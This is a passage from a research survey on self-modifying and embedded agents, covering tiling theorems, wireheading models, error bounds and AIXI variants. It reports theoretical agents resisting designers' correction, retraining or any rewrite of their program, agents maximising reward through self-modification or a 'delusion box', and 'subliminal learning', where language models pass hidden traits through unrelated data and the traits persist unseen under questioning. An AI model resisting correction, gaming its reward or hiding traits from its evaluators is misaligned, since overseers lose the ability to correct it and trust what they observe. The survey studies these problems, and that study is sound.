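Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, gives a more exact account of trust without proof. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, including statements about what a long computation will output. The probabilities are prices in a kind of market, where simple programs trade shares in statements and each share pays \$1 if its statement turns out to be true. Each day the method sets prices so that no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

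Garrabrant and colleagues prove that these probabilities have a form of self-trust. If $P_n$ is the probability on day $n$, and $m$ is a later day, then roughly

$$P_n\big(\varphi \mid P_m(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

In words, if the reasoner supposes that it will later give the statement $\varphi$ a probability above $p$, it should already give $\varphi$ a probability of about $p$ or more. (The exact theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold, because a sharp one would allow paradoxical statements about the probabilities.) A robot that learns it will be 95% confident tomorrow that a program never drops a crate can be about 95% confident today, even without knowing what argument will convince it. The robot that used T could not trust its successor's proofs in this way.

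However, the result holds only in the limit, so it guarantees nothing about any particular day. The early prices can be almost anything, so a robot that has to decide in its first week whether to overwrite its planner can't rely on them. The result applies only to the later beliefs of the same method, left running undisturbed, so it doesn't cover a new program or a damaged memory. It also doesn't cover decisions, so a robot could trust tomorrow's forecasts without trusting what its successor will do with them.

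One limited tiling result extends this trust to decisions. An agent that uses a logical inductor to choose its actions will, in the limit, expect no gain from handing control to certain other programs for a fixed number of steps. But those programs must be simple enough for the agent to work out their moves in advance, which avoids most of the problem of Vingean reflection. The number of steps also can't grow over time, because each step adds another approximation that has to be accurate enough.

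The proof also assumes that the agent can judge the consequences of actions it doesn't take. Logical inductors aren't good at this. If the market wrongly predicts that an edit would be harmless or disastrous, and the agent never makes it, no trader can profit by correcting the price. The agent can therefore remain wrong about self-modifications it has never tried, however long it learns.

### Demski's tiling theorems

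Abram Demski has continued the work on tiling with agents that maximize expected utility. In his 2024 post *Seeking Collaborators*, he said he knew of no other earlier tiling researcher who was still working on the problem. He explained in the comments that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach because probabilistic results seemed strong enough to him and their solutions looked less suspicious. He would rather prove that a whole system has some safety property, and that the property tiles, than require a proof for every action.

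A commenter asked whether designers need such theorems, since they could keep the basic learning algorithm fixed and let the AI become powerful through what it learns. The AI would then never have to approve a new version of the algorithm. Demski replied that if we don't understand the algorithm, we can't rule out that it contains inner agents with their own opinions about self-improvement. He also argues that if an AI would remove a safety measure given the chance, its designers are in conflict with it, even if they never intend to let it modify itself.

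*Understanding Trust*, which Demski published with Hsia and Rapoport in March 2025, defines one agent as trusting another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to make any of a stated list of modifications to the other agent. The paper sketches theorems for updateless decision theory. People had long said that updateless agents have no reason to rewrite themselves, but Demski and his colleagues knew of no published proof.

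Their simplest theorem is for an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, meaning its responses to everything it might ever observe. For any policy in which the agent rewrites itself, another policy produces the same outward behavior without any rewriting. If only outward behavior affects the result, the second policy is just as good, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this, because the agent makes every decision at once and so has no later decision to trust.

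They therefore turn to an earlier version of the theory, which chooses one response at a time:

$$\pi^*(o) = \arg\max_a E\big[u \mid \pi^*(o) = a\big]$$

Here $\pi^*(o)$ is the agent's response to observation $o$, $u$ is its utility, and the expectation uses its original probabilities. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button, loses its memory of the choice, and is told that it is choosing for the second time. It gets \$10 for pressing green both times, \$5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will choose red. An agent with this problem has a reason to modify itself, so the theorem has to assume that the problem doesn't arise.

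Now suppose that the agent is considering an edit that would force its later self to take a particular action. The proof that it has no strict preference for the edit goes as follows:

1. The edit is worth exactly as much as pretending to make it, if the later self would take that action anyway.
2. This is worth no more than the best possible combination of an ordinary action now and an action later.
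3. The agent expects to do at least as well as that combination if it knows only that its later self will choose the later part of it.
4. The later action that is best as part of the combination is also the best when considered by itself.
5. The agent knows that its later self will choose the action that is best by itself, so it can do at least as well without the edit.

The agent never has to know which action its later self will take, so the theorem allows for Vingean reflection. But Demski and colleagues admit that the assumption behind step 3 nearly rules this out. The agent has to know how good the later choice will be, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The theorem also covers only edits that change a single response, lead to no further edits, and are certain to work.

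The theorems also leave out much of what makes self-modification difficult for an embedded agent. They assume that hardware runs the software faithfully, which excludes the radioactive room. They also assume that an agent's rewards depend only on what it does, not on how it thinks, which excludes Botworld's Omega. Demski and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, since otherwise an environment could punish agents for tiling. And because all the expected utilities are calculated from the agent's own probabilities, the theorems don't show that those probabilities are accurate. An agent that starts out underestimating the chance that magnets can damage its planner may see no reason to correct that estimate in its successors.

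To make the theorems more realistic, Demski and colleagues want to combine updateless decision theory with logical induction, so that the agent no longer needs unlimited time to think. This combination has two problems. First, an updateless agent does what it would have committed to at the start, when a logical inductor's beliefs are close to arbitrary. Second, the agent would need probabilities for its own possible future states of belief, and a full description of one of these is much longer than any statement it has yet assigned a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified logical inductor that deals with the second problem, but Demski and colleagues offer only conjectures for the first.

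*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to go further by showing that if the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by some amount, its preference for an edit can be wrong by at most the same amount. It also argues that in an agent that learns, the average size of this error falls to zero. The argument depends on extra conditions about how the agent's choices in different situations are related. Without these conditions, the agent has to explore to reach the best result, which means trying actions that don't look best at the time. Exploration is dangerous if the actions include edits to the agent's own planner, because even if the average error over a million decisions is tiny, one of those decisions could be an edit that destroys the planner.

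## Which errors grow over repeated self-modification

The tiling theorems concern whether an agent would want to make a particular edit. If the agent can edit itself at every step for years, it also matters whether a small flaw in the first version stays small in the thousandth. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan, Daswani and Hutter, 2016) studies this for agents that plan perfectly. As in the model from *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, an action at step $t$ includes both a move in the world and the policy $\pi_{t+1}$ that will choose the next action. In another version of the model, the agent instead picks its next utility function, and its next policy is the best one according to that function. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a robot that gets better at stacking crates with practice may be following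 one fixed rule for turning its history into actions.

### Three ways to value the same edit

Everitt and colleagues' example is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves into a text interface. Its utility at each step is the reward it receives, between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface also lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it types the command depends on how it values the future, and Everitt and colleagues define three ways to do this:

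$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Hedonistic:}\quad & E\big[u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\big]\\
\text{Ignorant:}\quad & E\big[u_t + \gamma V^{\pi}\big]\\
\text{Realistic:}\quad & E\big[u_t + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\big]
\end{aligned}$$

The agent's present utility function is $u_t$, and $u_{t+1}$ is the one it will have after the action. $V$ is the value of all later steps if the policy in the superscript chooses the actions, and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The hedonistic agent judges each future step by the utility function it will have at that step. The ignorant agent uses its present utility function and assumes its present policy will keep choosing its actions. The realistic agent also uses its present utility function but expects the policy it installs to choose its actions.

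For example, suppose that the agent earns an average of 0.6 per step while it tries to win and 0.1 once it stops trying, and that $\gamma$ is 0.9. It can make a good move and type the command in the same step.

| Agent | Value of leaving itself alone | Value of typing the command | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Types the command |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Either |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Leaves itself alone |

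The hedonistic agent expects a utility of 1 at every step, for a discounted total of $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. After the modification it has no reason to play well, and in the worst case it cares only about surviving and stopping anyone from changing it back. The realistic agent expects a utility of 0.6 now and 0.1 at every later step, because it foresees that its next version won't try to win.

The ignorant agent is the formal case of an agent that doesn't understand its own embeddedness. It is indifferent between the two options, and would be equally indifferent to a command that wiped its program. Everitt and colleagues prove that it assigns the same value to any two policies that differ only in the edit they make. This holds because edits in their model have no direct effect on reward. If typing the command also earned a hundredth of a point, the ignorant agent would type it every time, much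 as the warehouse robot chose a fragile body because it was slightly faster.

Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with a dualistic view of the world will typically be ignorant in this sense. They add that an agent could have a world model that includes self-modification and still choose by the ignorant formula. Such an agent can represent itself as part of the world, and may even believe that it is, but doesn't use that belief when it chooses actions.

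Foresight alone isn't enough either. The hedonistic agent, as defined above, also assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. But it would type the command even if it predicted its successor's moves correctly, because it would still score those moves by the new utility function. Everitt and colleagues conclude that self-modification is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of its edits and judges the future by its current utility function. This conclusion covers only the agent's edits to itself, so a realistic agent might still hack the chess program to pay out rewards for lost games.

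### What the realistic agent keeps

The proof that realistic agents are safe proceeds one modification at a time. Suppose the agent's current policy is optimal, and the agent could replace it with one that would choose badly after some observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so the replacement would have lower expected utility than keeping the current policy, and an optimal policy won't make it. The next policy is therefore optimal too, and the same argument applies to it. A realistic agent can rewrite itself any number of times, for example to run faster, without doing worse by its original standard.

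Bill Hibbard had earlier proved that some optimal policy never modifies itself. This offers little protection, because it is also true of ignorant agents, for which not modifying themselves is one of many equally good options. The theorem by Everitt and colleagues covers every optimal policy.

But the theorem concerns how later policies behave, and correct behavior doesn't require understanding. A realistic agent could replace itself with a fixed table of moves, or with a planner that doesn't understand it is part of the world but happens never to change its own code, as long as the replacement performs equally well in the situations it will reach. So an agent's sound understanding of its own embeddedness may not survive self-modification, even if the resulting behavior does.

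The theorem also covers only histories that the agent's own choices can lead to, so a later policy may act badly on other histories. Action corruption, like that in the radioactive room, can produce such a history, but the model excludes these cases by assuming that only the agent's own actions can change the agent. It also assumes that the agent already knows the effects of each edit, and Everitt and colleagues name learning these effects as an important next step.

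A realistic agent protects its faults along with its strengths. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. If they meant its utility function to improve as it learned, it will want to become an agent that no longer learns. It may also remove its own tendency to explore, since exploring usually lowers its utility, and it would then be less likely to discover changes to itself that it hasn't tried.

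### Planners that fall slightly short

No real planner is perfect, so in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) consider four kinds of imperfection in the realistic agent. For each, they calculate how much utility the agent could lose from step $t$ onward, compared with the best it could do from there.

| Imperfection | What $\epsilon$ measures | Most the agent can lose |
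|---|---|---|
| It doesn't always choose the best action | Expected utility lost, as seen from the first step | $\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ |
| Its utility function is inaccurate | Largest error in the utility of a step | $\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$ |
| Its world model is inaccurate | Largest error in the probability of what it observes next | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$ |
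| It discounts the future too much | (The two discount factors take the place of $\epsilon$) | A fixed amount |

Only the first limit depends on $t$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the most an agent can earn is 10. If $\epsilon = 0.01$, an agent with an inaccurate utility function can lose at most 0.2, and one with an inaccurate world model at most about 1.65, however many times they have rewritten themselves. For an agent that sometimes chooses badly, the limit on the loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 0.1 at step 23 and about 1 at step 45. By step 67 it is about 10, so the agent could lose everything it can earn.

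This growth comes from discounting. At the first step, a loss that will occur at step 67 counts for less than a thousandth of the same loss occurring immediately. An agent whose total error may not exceed 0.01 can therefore adopt a chain of programs that work perfectly for 66 steps and never do anything useful again, because the discounted loss at the start is less than 0.01. Tětek and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that an agent can come close to the limit.

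Without self-modification, the same planner would choose again at step 67, and its error at that step would also be at most 0.01. Tětek and colleagues assume this about agents that can't modify themselves. A self-modifying agent may have replaced that planner long before step 67 with a program without that limit.

By contrast, an agent that chooses perfectly by a slightly wrong utility function or world model accepts only successors that choose perfectly by the same one. The thousandth version therefore makes the same mistakes as the first, and they do no more harm.

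The theorem establishes something milder than the paper's phrase "exponential deterioration" suggests. The limit describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say that not every such agent will do this badly. The proof doesn't involve one error causing another. If the agent's owners truly care ten times less about what happens 22 steps later, they have lost almost nothing. The result matters if they discounted the future only to make planning easier, which Tětek and colleagues think likely. A more patient agent is safer because the limit grows more slowly. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it takes about 229 steps to grow tenfold instead of 22.

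The limit also applies only to the average loss over what the agent might observe. In a variant of one of the paper's examples, an agent adopts a program that works well unless a particular observation comes up at the first step. The chance of this is one in a thousand, and if it happens, the program never does anything useful again. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expected loss is only 0.009, but in the unlucky case the agent loses 9 of a possible 10 units of discounted utility.

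A loss that doesn't grow can still be large. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the agent's total utility is at most 100, and it could lose up to 99.5 of that if its world model is off by one percentage point per step. In an environment that Tětek and colleagues constructed, where the agent gets no more utility after one bad observation, such an agent would lose about two thirds of the total.

Setting $\epsilon$ to zero in the result for imperfect choice gives the earlier safety theorem, with a shorter proof. Tětek and colleagues say the theorem holds only "almost surely" and that counterexamples to the original, stronger claim are easy to find. The distinction seems to matter only if some observations have probability zero, and the definitions in both papers exclude such observations.

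### Which kind of error is a false self-model?

A robot's planner is part of the world, so a robot that is wrong about its planner might seem like any other agent with an inaccurate world model. If it were, its losses wouldn't grow over repeated self-modification.

But the result for inaccurate world models doesn't cover this mistake. The belief whose error Tětek and colleagues limit is a belief about the next observation, and they assume that edits to the agent have no effect on it. Who will act later is a separate matter, and their agents always get it right, because they use the realistic formula. (Tětek and colleagues call an agent with an inaccurate world model "$\epsilon$-ignorant", but it isn't ignorant in the sense defined by Everitt and colleagues.)

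The reasoning behind the result doesn't carry over either. A robot that overestimates every crate's weight by one kilogram checks each proposed successor against that belief and rejects any that would plan badly by it, so the error stays the same size. An ignorant robot has no such check, so it may install a program that plans badly by any standard, including the robot's own.

A completely ignorant agent can do great damage with a single edit. With $\gamma = 0.9$, one bad edit can lose it 9 of a possible 10 units of utility, so the limit for imperfect choice already reaches its maximum at the second step. The risk of such an edit builds up over a lineage of ignorant agents. If each edit has a 2% chance of being bad, the lineage has only about a 13% chance of getting through a hundred edits without a bad one.

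The errors that could compound come from a self-model that is partly right. Suppose a robot knows that its planner runs on a chip but overestimates how well it would run on a cheaper one. It moves to a cheaper chip to save power, and its planner makes a few more mistakes. Some of these are about which chip to use next, so one failure to choose the best action leads to another. Neither paper proves that this happens. The robot might notice that it was moving fewer crates and return to the old chip, or its owners might step in, a possibility that Tětek and colleagues don't model.

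Some false beliefs about oneself would be harmless. A robot that is wrong about which side of its body its chip is on will approve the same edits as one that is right, if none of the edits depends on the chip's location.

Tětek and colleagues wonder whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model this knowledge wouldn't necessarily help, because the agent would have to reason about its errors with the same imperfect planner. They also acknowledge that the model is dualist, since self-modification happens only through special actions. A robot could change its own policy unknowingly through an ordinary action, such as walking past a strong magnet.

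### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In these models, a successor has only the traits that its builder gave it. Experiments with language models have found that a trait can also pass to a new model when nobody selected it and the training data doesn't mention it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 under the name "subliminal learning", and *Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

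1. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats.
2. They ask the teacher to continue sequences of random-looking numbers.
3. They discard every answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
4. They train another model, the student, on the remaining answers, without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favorite animal.

The student often names the teacher's animal. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the filter in Cloud's number experiments removed between 23% and 38% of the answers, and that each student trained on 10,000 of the rest. In the best-known case, the teacher loved owls. Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*, a second-hand summary, reports that the students named owls over 60% of the time, against a comparison rate of about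 12%. The method also worked when the teacher wrote code or worked through simple mathematics instead of listing numbers.

None of these experiments tested self-understanding. The traits were mostly simple, such as favorite animals and trees, which Cloud and colleagues consider a limitation, according to a Nature Asia press release. A test of self-understanding would have to check how a student treats changes to its own weights or memory, especially kinds of changes that neither it nor its teacher had encountered. The experiments do show that checking the content of the training data isn't enough to know what a successor will inherit.

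The teacher and the student normally have to start from the same base model, or from models that behave alike. As *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) notes, the effect didn't appear when they came from different ones. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. Suppose that the teacher differs from the base by a small change $\Delta_T$ in its parameters, and the student starts from the same base and takes a small training step $\Delta_S$ toward copying the teacher's outputs. When training minimizes the squared difference between the outputs, then to a first approximation

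$$\Delta_S \cdot \Delta_T = \alpha \lVert J \Delta_T \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step and $J$ describes how the outputs respond to the parameters. The two changes never point in opposite directions, whatever the data is about. The same numbers may do something entirely different to a model with another starting point. The need for a shared base may be partly due to using numbers, though. Vo and colleagues cite work by Aden-Ali and others in which ordinary language carried a trait between models with different architectures.

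Later experiments have found the effect in more models but also shown that it can be fragile. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports it in models that process both images and text, with stronger transfer when the student trains on more of the teacher's data. Nief and colleagues studied models whose weights anyone can download, including Alibaba's Qwen, and trained them with LoRA, a common method that adjusts a small add-on to the weights. With the add-on size that worked best, a Qwen student named wolves in about 50% of its answers, compared with 9% before training. This fell to 13% when they removed the standard opening instructions the student saw in training. A liking for dolphins never transferred, and the effect disappeared when they trained all the weights.

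Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) instead treats it as one case of a more general effect, in which a student learns a steering vector from its teacher. A steering vector is a fixed push added to a model's internal activity to change its behavior. Students trained on a steered teacher's number sequences always learned to reproduce the push, even if they didn't show the trait in words. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found that steered teachers passed on their biases far more reliably than teachers that had only received an instruction. The transfer might depend on LoRA and still work through a steering vector, so both explanations could be right. The result from Nief and colleagues is more relevant to a system that retrains all of its weights, but they could not check OpenAI's models, where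 the effect was strongest, because OpenAI doesn't disclose its training method.

Only Vo and colleagues followed this kind of transfer through many generations. They trained three Qwen teachers to prefer owls, then made ten generations of students from each. Every student was a fresh copy of the base model, trained on numbers its predecessor had generated. When asked about animals, the teachers mentioned owls in all their answers, first-generation students in 55.6%, and tenth-generation students in 21.1%. The untouched base model never mentioned them in 300 answers. The trait faded slowly instead of growing. But the researchers had picked two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter. Restarting from the base each time also leaves little room for changes to accumulate, so a system that kept editing the same weights might behave differently.

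The tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls when Vo and colleagues removed the standard opening instructions, but the students' internal activity was still shifted in the teachers' direction. Adding the students' own shift to the untouched base model made it mention owls, even without those instructions. Someone who had only questioned these successors without the standard instructions would have concluded that the trait was gone.

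## Agents designed from the start to model themselves

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agents avoid bad edits because they already know what each edit will do. An agent that has to learn this must consider possible worlds in which its own program can change, and take those changes into account when it plans. Since 2011, researchers have designed several idealized agents that meet at least one of these requirements.

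### A program that the world can rewrite

Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), describe agents much like AIXI, except that the environment holds their code and can read or overwrite it. In each step the agent proposes the program it would like to run next, and the environment determines which program it gets. The value of an action $a$ after a history $h$ is then

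$$v(h,a) = \sum_{o,\,c} \rho(o,c \mid ha)\,\big[\,w\,u(h') + v(h', c(h'))\,\big]$$

where $o$ is what the agent observes next, $c$ is the program the environment leaves it with, and $\rho$ is the probability of that pair. The new history is $h'$, its utility is $u$, and $w$ is the weight on that step. At the end of the expression, AIXI's formula would have the best action available. Ring and Orseau have $c(h')$, which is whatever action the new program selects. If $c$ always drives into the wall, the agent expects to drive into the wall.

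An infinitely fast device outside the world still runs the program. The agent can therefore represent a change to its code, but not damage to the computer running it or the heat the computer gives off.

One of these agents is designed only to survive: its utility is 1 in every step in which its program is identical to the original, and 0 otherwise. It knows that its program can change, but it would resist every rewrite, including one that corrected a mistake in its self-model. It can also become too cautious to learn. Suppose pulling a lever erases its program for one step before the environment restores it. The agent will eventually stop pulling the lever for good, so it will never find out if the lever later becomes harmless.

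An agent that works for reward can behave in the same way. Ring and Orseau give it a "delusion box", a device for changing its own inputs, and it uses the box to set its reward to the maximum. In the special case they consider, the only other program the agent could come to have is a very simple one that sets the reward to zero. Its reward therefore stays at the maximum exactly as long as its original program survives, so an agent that knows its environment will do whatever protects that program. Ring and Orseau argue for this result but do not prove it rigorously.

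### An agent that is only a pattern

Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), go further and remove the outside device, so that the environment also does the agent's computing. They first point out what an agent gains just from having its code and memory in the environment. It can in principle predict that people will update its software or give it new sensors, which they say AIXI, AIXItl and the Gödel machine can't do even in principle. (For AIXI this seems slightly too strong, since some of its possible worlds hand control to a new program.)

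Once the environment does the computing, actions and observations disappear from the mathematics. All that remains is a sequence of states $\pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$ of the part of the world that counts as the agent:

$$V(\pi_{<t}) = \sum_{\pi_t} \rho(\pi_t \mid \pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t}) + V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

Here $\pi_{<t}$ is the sequence before step $t$, $\pi_{1:t}$ is the sequence up to and including it, $\rho$ is the probability that the world turns the earlier states into $\pi_t$, and $\gamma_t$ is the weight on step $t$. The best agent is the initial program $\pi_1$ with the highest value among programs no longer than a set limit. Once $\pi_1$ is chosen, nothing is left to maximize, because the world determines everything that follows. Orseau and Ring conclude that only the programmers make a genuine choice, and that the programmers are part of the environment too.

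They illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. The agent is a square patch of cells containing a pattern called its heart, and its utility is 1 for as long as the heart lasts. Moving patterns called gliders can arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best agent is the starting patch whose heart lasts longest on average. Soon after the start, the boundary between the patch and its surroundings may blur or vanish, and the heart may drift away from its original cells.

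Such an agent might survive by learning where gliders come from and planning around them. But an inert wall of cells would do just as well if it stopped every glider. Orseau and Ring say that whether the best agent deals with self-reference depends on what works best in its environment. Their equation therefore doesn't require an agent to represent any changes to itself, even though the equation can represent all of them.

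Wyeth and Hutter accept that this model seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but it assumes so little that they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Bill Hibbard makes the more specific complaint that the framework gives no way to calculate $\rho$. Orseau and Ring themselves write that we greatly lack insight into $\rho$. The equation still gives a clear standard for comparing two programs in a world whose rules are known, such as the Game of Life. For a robot in a warehouse, $\rho$ would have to include the physics of the chip, the floor and the technicians.

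### Joint AIXI and the echo

Wyeth and Hutter stay much closer to AIXI. AIXI receives its actions as given and predicts only its inputs. Their variant, joint AIXI, uses Solomonoff induction to predict the whole interleaved sequence of actions and inputs, so each of its possible worlds also has to explain what the agent does. After a history $h$ and an action $a$, the probability of the next input $e$ is

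$$\xi(e \mid h a) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(h a e)}{\sum_i w_i\,\nu_i(h a)}$$

where each $\nu_i$ is a possible world that generates both actions and inputs, and $w_i$ is its prior weight.

This makes the agent's own actions count as evidence. Suppose the cleaning robot considers two worlds equally likely. In one, its planner works and turns the valve nine times out of ten. In the other, radiation has damaged the planner, which turns the valve one time out of ten. If the robot's record shows that it didn't turn the valve, the world with the damaged planner becomes nine times as likely as the other.

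Joint AIXI can therefore believe that its planner is faulty, but like AIXI, it still plans as if it will choose the best action at every later step. It even counts each good move it imagines while considering a plan as evidence that the planner works.

Joint AIXI's predictions also have weaker guarantees than AIXI's. Joint AIXI, like AIXI, is harder to compute than any of the worlds it considers, so no world in its hypothesis class generates its actions exactly, and Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't apply. Wyeth and Hutter found no useful guarantee about the actions, so they ask whether the agent will at least learn to predict its inputs if an adversary picks the actions.

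Joint AIXI can predict worse than AIXI even in a very simple world. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an environment that echoes each action, so an agent that sends a 1 receives a 1. They show that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability joint AIXI's predictor assigns to the whole run of correct echoes falls to zero. For AIXI's own predictor, this probability never falls below a fixed positive number, because the echo world has a fixed share of the prior. Joint AIXI also predicts the actions, so a world model that predicts every echo correctly can still lose weight by predicting the actions badly.

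No computable rule can produce such a sequence of actions. Joint AIXI isn't computable either, so it might produce one, but nobody has shown that it does. The result leaves open whether joint AIXI fails when it chooses its own actions.

A small change to the predictor, normalization, removes the problem for many environments. Some programs in Solomonoff's mixture stop printing, so the probabilities of the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Normalization rescales them to add up to 1, so probabilities of 0.6 for a 1 and 0.2 for a 0 become 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the normalized predictor eventually learns to predict any deterministic environment that its ordinary hypothesis class covers, whatever actions the agent takes. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes. They think the result is unlikely to extend to environments with an element of chance, but this is still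 an open problem. The result also covers only the agent's inputs, so it doesn't show that the agent learns to predict itself.

### Putting agent and world on one level

Joint AIXI's difficulty arises because it is harder to compute than the worlds it considers. Giving those worlds more computing power in the usual way, with an oracle, doesn't help. An oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer, such as whether a given program ever stops. If the worlds could use one, planning over them would be even harder, so AIXI would need a stronger oracle than theirs, and they still couldn't compute it.

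A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that use the same oracle. It avoids contradiction by answering at random when the true probability is exactly at the threshold in the question. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether it is more than 50% likely to print a 1, then prints a 0 if the answer is yes and a 1 if the answer is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program prints a 1 exactly 50% of the time, so a random answer is allowed.

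In 2015 Fallenstein, Soares and Jessica Taylor used this device to define reflective AIXI, whose possible worlds are programs that can consult the oracle. Reflective AIXI is itself such a program, so its hypothesis class includes worlds that contain a second reflective AIXI, and the guarantee that its predictions will converge on the truth applies again. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* offers an alternative without an oracle, the reflective universal inductor, a predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can use.

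Wyeth and Hutter think reflective AIXI deserves more attention, partly because a program can approximate some reflective oracles by revising its guesses until they are right, although it can never tell when it has finished. They say its main limitation is that it assumes unlimited computing power, which makes it unclear how the agent would treat its own repeated self-improvement. A robot that can already compute everything has little reason to want a faster planner. Wyeth also considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents that reason about others of equal or lower intelligence, so the model suits a builder better if the successor is no smarter than the builder.

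### Two agents that predict their own choices

A reflective oracle lets an agent predict itself, but the agent still has to use the prediction. Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an agent that does so. It keeps one model of its environment, which it updates on its inputs, and another of its own policy, which it updates on its actions. To choose an action, it looks one step ahead and assumes that its later actions will follow its self-model.

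Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI also looks one step ahead, but like joint AIXI it has a single model of actions and inputs together, in this case based on a reflective oracle:

$$a_t \in \arg\max_{a}\; E_\xi\Big[\sum_{i\ge t} \gamma_i r_i \;\Big|\; h a\Big]$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward at step $i$, $\gamma_i$ is its weight, and $\xi$ is the agent's joint model. This formula lacks the later "max" signs in AIXI's formula because the agent chooses one action and predicts the rest.

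| Agent | Does it predict its own actions? | Who makes the later choices in its plans? |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | An ideal planner |
| Joint AIXI | Yes, together with its inputs | An ideal planner |
| Self-AIXI | Yes, in a separate model | Whatever its self-model predicts |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Yes, together with its inputs | Whatever its joint model predicts |

This solves the problem of the radioactive room without a special repair. After several visits, self-reflective AIXI has a record of bad moves that tended to follow its entering the room, so it predicts more of them and stays out. Wyeth admits that the agent won't handle every kind of action corruption. If the environment always swaps two actions, the agent selects the one it wants to take, so it ends up taking the other. Hardened AIXI, his earlier design with Hutter, can allow for the swap.

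With a reflective oracle, the choice between separate models and a joint one matters less than it seems. Self-AIXI's two models together form one of the joint hypotheses that self-reflective AIXI considers. Conversely, one can split self-reflective AIXI's predictions into those about inputs and those about actions, and each of Self-AIXI's models includes the corresponding set. Each agent thus gives the other's beliefs a fixed share of its prior. Wyeth concludes that Self-AIXI can "approximately learn that it is an embedded agent", while self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't one.

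*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* classes Self-AIXI as "decoupled", its word for dualist, because Self-AIXI's actions never directly change its beliefs about the world. The paper's example of why this matters is a single game against an exact copy of oneself, where each player does better if both cooperate than if both defect. An agent with joint beliefs can treat its own decision to cooperate as evidence that its copy will cooperate too. Self-AIXI starts without that link, though by Wyeth's argument it could learn from experience that its copies' moves match its own. Each position seems right about a different situation. After enough experience, the two designs may believe much the same things, but when an agent can make an edit only once, its initial beliefs may decide the outcome.

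Wyeth's remark also means that an agent can lose a sound self-model as it learns. Suppose self-reflective AIXI starts with equal weight on a world in which nothing ever changes its planner and a world in which the planner has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing at each step. After 10,000 steps without a failure, the second world has only about 1/22,000 of the first one's weight. If the planner really is that safe, this is ordinary learning. But those steps aren't evidence against a world in which the planner fails only near a strong magnet, so the agent's caution about magnets still depends on its prior. Wyeth notes that these agents treat whatever structure designers build into them like a weak suggestion, and he isn't sure whether that is good.

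He also asks what would happen if such an agent read its own source code. It would presumably become almost certain of its next action, but it would still have to evaluate the alternatives before choosing. Its model never gives any finite history a probability of exactly zero, so the calculation is still well defined. It is an open question what the agent would conclude about the actions it almost certainly won't take.

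### Sink or swim

An agent that predicts its later choices can distrust them without good reason. In an example Wyeth credits to a reader called Diffractor, an agent that swims very well wants to get from one island to another, but would much rather stay where it is than drown. Its best plan is to jump in and swim. Once in the water, however, it could also choose to sink, and an agent that plans only one step ahead has to predict which it will do.

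Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0 and drowning is worth −100. If the agent thinks it will drown with probability $p$, jumping has an expected value of $(1-p) - 100p = 1 - 101p$, so it stays whenever $p$ is above about 1% and never discovers that it would have swum. AIXI would jump because it assumes it will make the best choice in the water.

A self-modifying robot may refuse to install a better planner because it doesn't trust what it would do afterwards, even if it faces no Löbian obstacle. Wyeth sees a trade-off for designers. They can build an agent that trusts itself by letting it plan all its later actions, but that agent can't take account of radiation that changes those actions.

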